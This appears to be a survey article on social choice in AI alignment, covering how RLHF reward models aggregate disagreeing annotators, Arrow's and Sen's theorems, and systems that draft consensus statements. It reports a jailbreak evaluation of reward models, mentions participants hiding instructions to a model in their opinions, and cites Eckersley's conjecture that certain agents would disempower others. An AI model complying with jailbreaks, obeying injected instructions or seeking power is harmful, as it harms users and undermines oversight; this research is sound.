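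This happens because the Borda count replaces utilities with something like percentiles. Each person gives a response a score equal to the share of responses they like less, with ties counting half, and the Borda count averages these scores. A response cannot score higher than first place, however much someone gains from it. This cap hurts the poorer students in the college example, but it can also be useful because it stops a small group from controlling the result by caring more than everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

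The Borda order matches the order by average utility in some cases, for example when hidden context scatters the utility of every response around its average in the same way, independently for each response, as ordinary noise might. Treating disagreement as noise is then harmless for the ranking. It can make the ranking wrong when people disagree much more about some responses than about others.

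A different fitting method would not solve this in general, because Theorem 3.4 of the same paper shows that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. The proof uses two responses, one of which is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, the other response is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In a second population, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. The comparisons split evenly in both populations, so any such method gives the same answer for both and is wrong about at least one. Noothigattu and colleagues had objected in 2018 that the kidney study's weights measured predictability, not value. The theorem proves a closely related point, although Siththaranjan and colleagues do not cite them.

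The proof assumes that annotators always choose the response they prefer. Even if they sometimes choose the other one, their combined labels may not show how strongly they feel. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a student who gains 10 from the grant information chooses it almost every time, while a student who loses 1 still chooses it 27 per cent of the time. With the same 80 to 20 split, 42 per cent of all labels favour the information. The labels would look the same if every student lost 0.34 from it.

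Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled labels leave this ambiguity whenever the chance of choosing a response is not a linear function of the gap in utility. Knowing which comparisons came from the same person can help. They report that, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the population's mix of preferences.

### Reasons to misreport

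The Borda count gives people a reason to vote tactically. In the 23-voter example, B won once two of its supporters moved A above C, which they could have done while still preferring C to A. An annotator could do the same by marking A as better whenever A and C appear together.

Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators may gain by misreporting their preferences, and that this makes deployed systems vulnerable. The severity of the problem depends on the annotators. They can gain from a false label only if they care how the model behaves and have some idea of how others will vote. The *HREF* annotators earned 16 dollars an hour for comparing answers and had little reason to misreport. A campaign group whose members rate a chatbot's answers about an election would have more reason to, and could coordinate enough labels to affect the model.

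### Taking the majority first

A developer with several labels for each pair can keep only the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. This changes the voting rule, although it looks like data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues note that it produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which the winner depends on how the choices are counted. Five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. If each person's choices count separately, red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, so an idealised reward model ranks red first. If the developer first reduces each pair of colours to the majority's choice, blue ranks first because it beats both red and green by three to two.

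Maura-Rivero and colleagues think red is the wrong answer because three of the five people put blue first. Red has some merit, though, because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. The Borda count tends to favour such compromises. Critics of the rule complain that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate, and people often complain that chatbots are bland too.

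With the 23 voters, each option wins one contest, so the majority step produces a three-way tie. The reward model would then give all three the same score, and what the chatbot wrote would depend on the starting model's tendencies.

Halpern and colleagues state that many prominent systems reduce disagreement to majority labels. They include Constitutional AI as an example, which is doubtful because Bai and colleagues trained on the AI judge's probabilities for the two options. Taking a majority also requires more than one label per pair. If only one annotator sees each pair, pooling the labels results in the Borda count again.

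The format of the data limits which other rules a developer could use. Suppose one of two people ranks three responses B, A, C and the other ranks them C, A, B. Every pairwise comparison is a tie. If the rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A instead, the comparisons are still all ties, but the first-place votes have changed. A developer therefore cannot determine the plurality winner from pooled comparisons, or the instant-runoff winner, since that rule also counts first places. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, among rules that give fixed points for each place in a ranking, only Borda can be implemented with pooled comparisons. A developer could still use the Copeland rule because it needs only pairwise majorities.

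### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version the model learns an average μ(y) and a spread s(y) for each response, and the chance that an annotator prefers y to z is

Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²)),

with Φ as in the Thurstone-Mosteller model. A large spread pulls the chance towards 50 per cent, so the model can represent disagreement about a response without changing its average. The other version, which they call categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores.

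They tested both versions on Anthropic's comparisons for a helpful and harmless assistant. Annotators had judged half of these for helpfulness and half for harm, and a reward model trained on all of them is not given the standard used for each. They then used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. In each pair, one response was safe and the other complied. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often it gives the higher score to the response that annotators judged more helpful.

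| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harm only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

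The risk-averse versions judge a response by the first percentile of its scores. Suppose a harmful answer has an average score of 1 and a spread of 1, because it is helpful by one standard and terrible by the other, while a safe refusal has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.2. At the first percentile, the harmful answer scores about −1.3 and the refusal about 0, so the refusal ranks higher despite its lower average.

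The risk-averse categorical model scored the harmful response higher in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, but its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower. The improvement came from the risk aversion, since the categorical model without it scored the harmful response higher in 60 pairs.

The models' scores also showed that the data combined two standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses, with the rest coming from hidden context. For the version with an average and a spread, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harm data, but 0.53 on the two together. The categorical version's values were lower but showed the same drop.

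This is decent evidence that the method can find a conflict that nobody has labelled, but Siththaranjan and colleagues had made the conflict sharper than in the original data. Anthropic's annotators had mostly judged harm on prompts that invited it and helpfulness on ordinary requests, so a reward model could predict the standard from the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the human annotators, its labels matched theirs only 63 per cent of the time. The researchers also tested only which responses the reward models scored higher, and did not train a chatbot on the scores to see whether it resisted jailbreaks.

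Risk aversion suits this experiment because a response that is helpful by one standard and harmful by another should usually be avoided. It would not help the poorer students, because the first percentile for the grant information is −1, from the richer students who find it annoying, while leaving it out scores 0 for everyone. A risk-averse model would leave it out, as the standard one does. Theorem 3.4 still applies, so learning a range of scores cannot reliably recover the average either. The spread is more useful as a warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers inspect the responses with large spreads before releasing a model, which might reveal that the grant information mattered a great deal to a few students.

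### Pooled comparisons in current training

How much these results matter depends on how much developers still rely on pooled human comparisons. In 2026, Halpern and colleagues described comparisons as the typical data for training reward models in standard RLHF. As examples, they cite the 2020 work on summarization and InstructGPT from 2022, and their sources on majority labels date from 2020 to 2024. Their survey is therefore good evidence that researchers still study the method, but weak evidence of how developers trained their models in 2025 and 2026.

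Replacing human annotators with a language model does not by itself avoid the problem. In Constitutional AI, each label is based on a randomly drawn principle, which is hidden context for the reward model. Under ideal conditions, the reward model ranks responses by how often they win across all 16 principles, as if each principle were a voter. The labels can therefore favour something that one principle strongly forbids if several others mildly favour it.

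The theorem does not have this consequence when a program can check the answer, as it can for many math problems, because the reward need not depend on anyone's preferences. It matters most for questions about politics, manners or personal advice, where the reward has to depend on someone's judgment and people often disagree.

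## Impossibility theorems applied to AI in 2018 and again in 2023

A reward model that follows the Borda count fails independence, one of Arrow's five conditions. Every rule must fail at least one of them, so Arrow's theorem was enough to show that RLHF would have some defect of this kind. Prasad's 2018 chapter on value alignment had already reviewed the theorem, along with a paradox about individual rights. At about the same time, Peter Eckersley, then at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, turned to impossibility theorems about future populations. In October 2023, Abhilash Mishra, of Equitech Futures and the University of Chicago, applied Arrow's theorem and the paradox about rights to RLHF.

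### Sen's paradox

People often object that majority rule is illiberal, since it would let your neighbours decide the colour of your walls. Sen (1970) considered rules that protect some personal choices by giving at least two people each a pair of options between which their own preference is decisive. He proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that no such rule can accept every combination of rankings and also respect unanimity, which means never choosing an option when there is another that everyone prefers.

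Suppose two colleagues, Ruth and Leo, share a chatbot that can be set to swear in nobody's replies, only in Ruth's, or only in Leo's. Ruth dislikes swearing, but would rather put up with it herself than have it encourage Leo. Leo enjoys it and thinks Ruth would benefit from it even more.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Nobody's replies | Ruth's replies | Leo's replies |
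| Leo | Ruth's replies | Leo's replies | Nobody's replies |

Ruth has the right to decide what the chatbot writes to her, and she would rather it swore at nobody than at her, so the rule cannot choose "Ruth's replies". Leo has the same right over his own replies, and he would rather it swore at him than at nobody, so the rule cannot choose "nobody's replies". That leaves "Leo's replies", but both of them prefer "Ruth's replies" to "Leo's replies", so unanimity excludes it too.

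The conflict arises because each of them cares what the other reads. If they cared only about their own replies, the chatbot could swear at Leo but not at Ruth, and neither would object. Julian Blau proved in 1975 that the paradox always depends on nosy preferences of this kind. Other critics, including the philosopher Allan Gibbard, thought Sen's condition left out an important part of having a right, the ability to bargain it away. Ruth could agree to put up with the swearing if Leo goes without it, and both would be happier than if each had insisted on their right.

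### Eckersley on conflicts between principles

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, quickly set Arrow's theorem aside. He thought some of its constraints, such as the assumption that nobody can compare one person's preferences with another's, might not apply to AI systems. He worried instead about theorems on conflicts between moral principles, which can arise even within one person's thinking. An early version of the paper was a poster at the 2017 NIPS conference.

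His simplest example comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and combines four principles about which populations are better.

- **Quality.** There is some population of equally happy people, say at a welfare of 100, that is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, say at 3 or below.
- **Dominance addition.** Raising these happy people to 101 and adding a crowd of others at 1 does not make things worse, because everyone already there gains and the new lives are worth living.
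- **Inequality aversion.** If the crowd is the right size, it is at least as good for everyone to be at 2 as for a few to be at 101 and the rest at 1.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** It is better still for the same number of people all to be at 3.

The last three steps imply that a population at 3 is better than the happy one, which contradicts the first principle. An AI that gives every outcome a single score has to violate at least one of the four principles, because scores cannot form a cycle. Eckersley had in mind autonomous weapons, risk assessments in criminal courts and software that allocates doctors' time. He thought dilemmas like those on the Moral Machine website had received too much attention, since a real car would hardly ever face one.

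He also considered whether an AI could avoid the problem by learning its objective from people, and cited the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as an example. He concluded that it could not if the learned network still ranked every outcome, because the same principles would show up in the human supervisors' choices. He made this impossibility argument about reward models more than four years before Mishra made his.

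Eckersley's solution was to make the objective uncertain. In one version, the AI may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that it must then leave at least two steps in any such circle unranked, because if only one were unranked, the others would determine its ranking by transitivity.

In the other version, the AI assigns a probability to one outcome being better than another. Every complete ranking reverses at least one step of a cycle, so the probabilities of reversing each step add up to at least 1. In a cycle of n steps, at least one step therefore has a probability of 1/n or more of being reversed. The same bound applies to the 23 voters whose majorities form a cycle. An AI that is equally likely to use the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB contradicts each majority a third of the time, and no mixture of rankings can bring all three probabilities below that.

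Eckersley suggests that an uncertain AI could take the action most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask a human. He accepts that none of the available strategies is ideal. Asking a human is hardly practical for a chatbot with millions of users. The AI also cannot average over the possible rankings to get a single score, because that score would again rank everything and be certain to violate one of the principles. Distributional preference learning has the same limitation when developers reduce its range of scores to one number for training.

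Eckersley also conjectured that powerful agents certain of their open-ended objectives would nearly always try to disempower others, while agents uncertain of their objectives would tolerate others unless those others threatened many objectives at once. He did not prove either claim. The second seems especially doubtful, since an agent can be unsure about ethics and still find it useful to have more power while it decides.

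### Mishra's argument about RLHF

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, asks whether annotators could train a model democratically even if they were representative of its users. The argument has five steps:

1. RLHF combines the rankings of several annotators, each of whom can rank all the possible conversations consistently.
2. A democratic procedure should meet Arrow's conditions.
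3. By Arrow's theorem, no procedure meets them all when there are three or more conversations to rank.
4. Users also have private preferences that nobody else should override, such as a student's wish not to encounter language the student considers racist.
5. By Sen's theorem, a procedure that accepts all rankings and respects unanimity can guarantee such protection to at most one person.

Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that there is no "unique voting protocol" for aligning AI democratically, and from Sen's theorem that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible. Mishra therefore recommends that developers disclose their voting rule, for example in the model card that describes a model to its users, and that they align models with particular groups instead of with everybody.

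Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all its conditions, but it leaves open whether one rule is still clearly the best. To show that rules can disagree, Mishra uses an example in which 30 per cent of annotators rank three options 1, 2, 3, 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1 and 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. Plurality chooses option 2, which has the most first places, and instant runoff chooses option 1. (The paper gives these results the wrong way round.) This disagreement comes from counting these particular ballots in two ways and does not depend on Arrow's theorem.

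It would also be a mistake to infer that all rules are equally bad because each violates a condition. Consider three ways to rank a chatbot's responses:

| Rule | The only condition it violates |
|---|---|
| Follow one annotator's ranking and ignore everybody else | No dictator |
| Rank the responses alphabetically | Unanimity |
| Rank the responses by Borda count | Independence |

Each rule fails exactly one condition, but few people would consider the alphabetical rule as good as the Borda count. The theorem also doesn't measure how often a rule violates a condition. A rule fails independence even if it violates it on only one profile in a million.

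Mishra's example of Sen's paradox has two annotators and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that the matter is complicated. In the paper, the first annotator ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the second ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". These rankings do not produce a contradiction, because the second annotator's ranking, taken as the collective one, respects both protected preferences and the only preference the two share. To produce the paradox, the second annotator would have to rank "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "complicated" last.

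This slip does not affect Sen's theorem. The more serious problem with the example is that what a model tells everyone about a party is not anyone's private business in the way that Ruth's replies are hers. The student's wish is a better example, and a chatbot could satisfy it by avoiding such language with that student. Nobody else has reason to object unless they care about what the student reads.

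Mishra goes further and claims that any AI trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. This doesn't follow, because Sen proved that every rule fails for some combination of rankings, which a developer may never encounter. If all users want the same thing, a model can satisfy them all.

The case for disclosure is stronger and does not depend on either theorem. If the same annotators' rankings can produce different winning responses depending on how a developer combines them, outsiders need to know which method the developer used. Mishra reported that OpenAI's system cards did not give a voting rule, but a developer using standard RLHF may not know that it is using one. It would be more useful for developers to publish how many people judged each pair, whether training used every annotator's choice or only the majority's, and which responses they chose for comparison.

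### Weakening independence

Conitzer and colleagues respond to Arrow's theorem mainly by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the case for giving it up with Gerry Mackie's argument about the 2000 US presidential election. Independence requires the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader. But Nader was on the ballot, so he was not irrelevant in the ordinary sense, and voters' opinions of him were as observable as their opinions of the other two. The main argument for keeping independence is that rules without it are easier to manipulate.

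A weaker form of independence is worth keeping because it can still prevent some of the worst results. Conitzer and colleagues recommend that adding a near-copy of one option should not change whether a different option wins. In their example, 52 per cent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed separately and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins a plurality vote with 48 per cent. This condition matters for RLHF because a language model often produces several responses that are almost the same. The Borda count violates it badly.

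Standard RLHF already violates independence, although nobody deliberately chose the Borda count. Conitzer and colleagues propose choosing a rule deliberately, asking a jury to rank the same responses, and combining the rankings with that rule before fitting the reward model. If ranked pairs were used to combine the 23 voters' rankings, the training data would put B above C and C above A, with no cycle for the scores to contradict. Developers could adopt this with few other changes to current training, but they would have to pay several people to judge the responses to each prompt.

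### Using utilities instead of rankings

Asking annotators for scores from 0 to 10 is not enough to escape Arrow's theorem. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, explains that the impossibility remains when utilities measure only how strongly each person feels, on that person's own scale. It disappears when utilities can be compared between people, even if the comparison shows only who is worse off. A developer could then choose the response whose least satisfied user is better off than the least satisfied user of any other response, without adding up scores.

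These comparisons need not be exact. Sen observes that we can be confident Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans combined lost, even if we cannot put everybody's feelings on a common scale. But self-reported satisfaction can mislead, because people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to be content with very little. A model trained on such reports would underestimate what they need.

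Ordinary pairwise labels don't record how responses affect people, so developers would have to collect ratings or other evidence of this. People can also exaggerate their ratings. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three people whose honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. The first can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. A developer could instead use the median, which stays at 6 either way, but this would ignore how strongly the first person objects.

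### Restricting the preferences

Majority voting cannot produce a cycle if people's preferences are similar enough in structure. Suppose an odd number of annotators judge answers only by length, and each prefers answers closer to their own ideal length. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majority voting always gives a consistent ranking in this case.

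The 23 voters do not have single-peaked preferences. When three options lie on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last, but some of these voters rank A last, some B and some C. Sen points out that majorities are especially inconsistent when people are dividing something and each wants the largest share. They may be more consistent on an issue such as famine, which outrages most people.

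Developers can't choose what annotators prefer, but they can ask about one quality at a time. The problem returns if they later combine several qualities into one score. Single-peaked preferences also don't make a standard reward model follow the majority. The five people who ranked colours all had such preferences, with red between green and blue, and the Borda count still disagreed with majority voting.

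### Training several models

Mishra's recommendation to align models with narrower groups is also a response to the theorems. Conitzer and colleagues compare it to friends splitting up to eat at different restaurants so that nobody has to go somewhere they hate. Developers could divide people in advance, for example by country, or collect everyone's feedback first and then group people who agree.

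Arrow's theorem still applies when people are split into groups with their own AI systems, provided a group has at least two people and three options. Splitting helps only if people within each group disagree less, or less often in ways that produce cycles. It is technically easy for developers who already train separate versions of a model, but some decisions need a single system. Conitzer and colleagues mention the US federal government, which could not use two systems for all its citizens without in effect splitting the country. They also warn that separate AIs with different goals may conflict.

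### From impossibility to trade-offs

Mishra added little to the theory that Prasad had reviewed five years earlier. The new parts were restating it in terms of annotators and conversations, and advising that voting rules be published. Prasad had proposed approval voting as a way forward, whereas Mishra did not consider ratings, weaker forms of independence or restricted preferences. Mishra believed that nobody had formally studied these theorems in the context of RLHF. That may well be true of Arrow's and Sen's theorems, but Mishra did not cite Eckersley's earlier argument about learned objectives.

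Social choice theorists had become less pessimistic about impossibility theorems long before these were applied to AI. In his 1998 Nobel lecture, published the following year, Sen explained that theorists prove a rule is the only one with certain properties by adding conditions until a single rule remains. One more condition can rule out that one too, so impossibility theorems will always lie close to useful results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that most theorists now study the trade-offs between procedures instead of treating Arrow's theorem as a reason to despair.

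Later work on AI has followed them. Conitzer and colleagues mention Mishra in a footnote, then discuss how to choose between rules. *Representative Social Choice* interprets its own impossibility results as trade-offs between fairness and utility that developers should manage openly.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) develops the reply based on utilities. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the same features, as in the Moral Machine model. A person's average utility from a system's decisions then depends only on the average features of those decisions, which makes it much easier to find the policy with the highest total utility. The method can also limit how much any individual or group may lose.

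In the college chatbot example, total utility is highest if the chatbot always mentions the grant, which lowers each richer student's utility by 1. Under a limit that no one may lose more than 0.5 on average, the chatbot should mention it half the time, and the poorer students gain 5 each instead of 10. The paper tests its methods on people's preferences about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. Because the methods add up utilities, they rely on comparing them between people, and the limits on harm also depend on measuring each person's losses correctly.

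## Modelling each person separately, then combining them

A standard reward model pools everyone's comparisons, so a developer who fits one can no longer choose freely among voting rules or welfare functions. The Moral Machine researchers instead fitted a model to each visitor and then averaged the models. From 2022, several groups built language-model systems with a similar design, which predict each person's view separately and then apply an explicit rule to the predictions.

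### Drafting a statement for a small group

People disagree about whether Britain should renationalise its railways, so a model trained to please a typical user will displease many actual ones. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind to write statements that a group could accept despite such disagreements. Across training and testing, 3,211 people in the UK took part in 746 groups, at a total cost of about £46,000. The system works in five steps:

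1. Four or five participants each write a short opinion on the same question.
2. The language model reads the question and the opinions and drafts 16 statements.
3. A reward model reads one participant's opinion and one draft, and predicts how much that participant will agree. It does this for every participant and every draft.
4. A social welfare function combines the predictions for each draft into a single score.
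5. The participants see the draft with the highest score and rate their agreement on a seven-point scale.

The third step uses one network for everyone, replacing the individual models of the Moral Machine system, which had to fit 23 weights to each visitor from about 14 answers. The network uses the written opinion to identify whose view to predict, so it can make a prediction about someone who has given no ratings, as long as that person writes a paragraph.

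For the fourth step, Bakker and colleagues used a family of welfare functions with one adjustable number, α, which sets how much inequality matters:

W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + u_n^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α)),

where u₁ to u_n are the participants' predicted agreement. At α = 0 this is the ordinary average, which they call utilitarian. As α approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit it approaches the agreement of the least satisfied person, which they call Rawlsian. The three versions can choose different drafts. Suppose the predicted ratings of three people are as follows.

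| Draft | Ratings | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7, 7, 2 | 5.33 | 4.61 | 2 |
| Second | 6, 6, 3 | 5.00 | 4.76 | 3 |
| Third | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4 |

The first draft scores highest on the average, the second on the geometric mean and the third on the lowest rating. But when Bakker and colleagues compared the three functions on real groups, they found no reliable difference in average agreement or in the strongest dissenter's agreement. They suggest that the utilitarian version already took minority views into account, since its statements also pleased the strongest dissenter more than those of simpler models did.

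Another reason may be how they trained the reward model. It learned from pairs of drafts rated by the same person, and the training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 3 to every score for the third person in the table would therefore leave the loss unchanged. The first draft would still have the higher average, but the second would now have the higher lowest score. Choosing by the lowest score requires knowing how one person's scores compare with another's, and the training data contain no direct evidence of this. Bakker and colleagues say they assumed comparable preferences for simplicity.

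### Did the selection step help?

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of prompted language models more than 70 per cent of the time. They also rated one another's opinions, which gave a human baseline.

| Comparison | Topics covered in training | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average statement against average opinion | 78% | 76% |
| Best-rated statement against best-rated opinion | 65% | 59.5% |

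The second row is the harder test, but neither comparison is quite fair to the humans, who were stating their own views rather than looking for a compromise. On questions that had initially divided a group, one of the system's statements got at least mild agreement from everyone 41 per cent of the time.

Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements were tailored to the group or bland enough to suit anybody. They sometimes left one or two opinions out of the prompt without telling the participants. People whose opinions were left out rated their agreement about half a point lower on the seven-point scale, but rated the writing quality about the same. This is good evidence that the system used the opinions it received.

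The evidence that the welfare function itself mattered is weaker. A version of the system that produced a single draft, with no predictions or selection, did almost as well. In a regression on the agreement ratings, the selection step had a coefficient of 0.12, compared with 0.40 for training the language model on well-written statements. Both effects were statistically significant, but the training seems to have contributed more than the selection step.

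### Conitzer and colleagues' two proposals

Conitzer and colleagues proposed two ways to train general-purpose chatbots. The first adds an explicit aggregation step to RLHF. The simpler version of this, mentioned earlier, combines a jury's rankings before fitting the reward model.

The other version resembles the third and fourth steps of Bakker and colleagues' system. A model learns to predict an evaluator's rating of a response from facts about the evaluator. The developer then draws up a large sample of profiles to represent the people the chatbot will affect, predicts a rating for each profile, and combines the ratings with a welfare function to produce the reward. If the developer leaves out the facts about evaluators, the model is the usual reward model.

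In the college chatbot example, suppose the model correctly predicts how much each customer gains or loses from information about the grant. The chatbot then mentions the grant if the developer takes the average of these predictions and omits it if the developer takes the median. The developer benefits from having to choose between them explicitly, and can be asked to defend the choice, whereas pooling the comparisons leaves the grant out without anyone deciding to omit it.

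Conitzer and colleagues suggest that evaluators could approve responses, rank some of them, or comment in their own words instead of rating them. A language model would then translate this feedback into ratings. That model could make mistakes, which would affect the predictions.

The second proposal is to simulate a collective decision. For each training prompt, the system uses the predicted ratings to choose a winning response, and the language model learns to imitate the winners without reinforcement learning. The most radical version skips this training too. Each time a user asks something, the system generates many responses, predicts how every profile in the sample would rate them, and returns the winner. The Moral Machine system was meant to do something similar in a car.

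| Step | Moral Machine system (2018) | Vote when a user asks (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Collect judgments | Choices between two accident outcomes | Ratings, rankings or comments on responses, with facts about the evaluators |
| Model the people | A separate list of weights for each voter | One model that predicts ratings from facts about a person |
| Represent the population | The average of all the weights | A sample of profiles |
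| Decide | A voting rule applied to rankings from the averaged model | A voting rule applied to the ratings predicted for each profile |

In both systems, learned models vote on a case that no human voter has seen. The newer design writes its own options, while the car has to choose from those available on the road. The newer design also counts votes from profiles that may not correspond to any real person.

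The most important change, in the third row, is that a sample of profiles preserves the disagreement that averaging the weights removed. The choice of voting rule can therefore again change which response the user sees.

Conitzer and colleagues compare simulated decisions to the work of Bakker and colleagues rather than to the 2018 system, although Conitzer had suggested in 2017 that models of people could vote. They cite the 2016 paper by Greene and colleagues for a related idea, in which the voters are ethical principles. Evaluators would explain their rankings by saying how well each response satisfies the principles on a fixed list. The system would learn to rate responses by each principle separately and to combine the ratings.

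Conitzer and colleagues ran no experiments on these methods. Holding a vote on every prompt would take a lot of computation. With 16 responses and 100 profiles, the system would need to predict 1,600 ratings before the user saw a response. A language model trained to imitate past winners would need much less computation per prompt, since the voting happens only during training, but it may imitate them badly on prompts unlike those it trained on.

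### Five statements for a divided public

A single statement is a poor summary of opinion on abortion, because a sentence both sides accept will reveal little about what either believes. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, therefore looked for a short list of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers. Voting theory usually assumes the options are known in advance. Fish and colleagues point out that the 2016 Brexit referendum offered only two options, so no intermediate option could win, however popular it might have been. They wanted a process that could choose from every statement anyone might write.

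Fish and colleagues use a language model to predict how a given participant would rate a statement and to write new statements that many participants would rate highly. They relate the prediction task to virtual democracy and cite the Moral Machine, food-donation and kidney systems, all of which worked with fixed options.

With 100 participants and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The process looks for the statement whose 20th-highest predicted rating is as high as possible, adds it to the list, and sets aside the 20 people who rate it highest. It then repeats this with the remaining 80, and so on until nobody is left.

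If the model performs both tasks perfectly, the list satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. This means that no group of 20 people would all rate some missing statement "excellent", say, while all rating the statements assigned to them lower. Suppose there were such a group. At the start of the round in which the process first set aside one of its members, all 20 were still available, so the process could have found a statement with 20 ratings of "excellent" or better. Because it always picks the statement with the highest 20th rating, everyone it set aside in that round, including that member, must have received a statement they rated at least "excellent", which contradicts the assumption.

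The argument uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't matter how much better "exceptional" is than "excellent". But the words must mean roughly the same thing to different people. This is one of the weaker kinds of comparison between people that Sen showed are enough to escape Arrow's theorem.

Fish and colleagues tested the process in August 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and added the results to a revised version of their paper. They asked 100 US residents to explain their views on abortion and rate five example statements. The process produced three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated these statements. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement, and 84 of the 100 said their assigned statement captured their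 view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

This figure is high partly because the researchers chose the matching that maximised the average rating, and partly because people are likely to find something they agree with among five different positions. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o all the participants' answers in a single prompt and asked it for five statements. With the same kind of matching, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings. The average rating was 5.31 for the process and 5.15 for the single prompt, on a scale from 0 to 6.

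They also looked for groups that either list had neglected, using the statements from the other list as alternatives. The largest group they found had five members for the process and nine for the single prompt, so the process did better on this measure too. Neither list violated the condition, which would take a group of 20, but five alternatives are a small part of what people might have wanted to say.

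Other researchers still aimed for a single statement. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, one of Bakker's co-authors, and colleagues built a system that combines predicted rankings of drafts using a voting rule devised by Markus Schulze. According to Fish and colleagues, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats the choice of each word or word fragment as a collective decision instead of comparing finished drafts.

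### When the predictions are wrong

All these systems rely on predicting people correctly. Fish and colleagues tested this by hiding one of each participant's five ratings and asking GPT-4o to predict it from the other four and the written answers. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 87 per cent of the time. It did almost as well when both ratings were of the same statement, so its accuracy did not come only from predicting which statements were popular.

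The follow-up paper *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) works out how much such errors weaken the guarantee. If the language model writes perfect statements and no prediction is wrong by more than β points, the guarantee for a group of 20 weakens by at most 2β points. When all its members would rate some missing statement at least θ, at least one of them must have been assigned a statement they rate θ − 2β or higher. If the errors are in the writing, and the model finds statements with only half the support of the best possible one, a group has to be twice as large before the process is sure to respect its claim.

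Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process with access to the same imperfect predictions can improve on the 2β bound. The bound is reassuring when every error is small, but an average error of 0.93 does not limit the largest error. If a few predictions are wrong by three points, 2β is 6, the full width of the scale, and the bound no longer rules out any outcome.

When one language model simulates every voter, its predictions may be wrong in the same way for everyone with an unusual view. These shared errors are a further problem because they do not cancel out as independent errors tend to. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that developers must study and counteract bias against groups and viewpoints. They also warn that a participant could hide instructions to the model in a written opinion.

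As a safeguard, they propose checking the result with real votes. Participants would rate the five statements alongside statements written by other participants, and the list would stand only if none of the participants' statements revealed a neglected group. This protects people from the model's mistakes when someone has written down what the model missed, but it also requires some of the work that the predictions were supposed to save.

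Boehmer and colleagues built their own version of the process, called PROSE, which needs only some text from each person and a total word limit. They tested it on three sets of 80 patient reviews of medicines and on suggestions from 41 people for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The table shows the average score, from 1 to 6, that people were predicted to give their assigned statements.

| Source of the texts | PROSE | Statements for clusters of similar people | One prompt with all the texts | One prompt with only the topic |
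|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 3.14 | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | 3.87 | 3.28 | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 3.02 | 2.75 | 3.15 |
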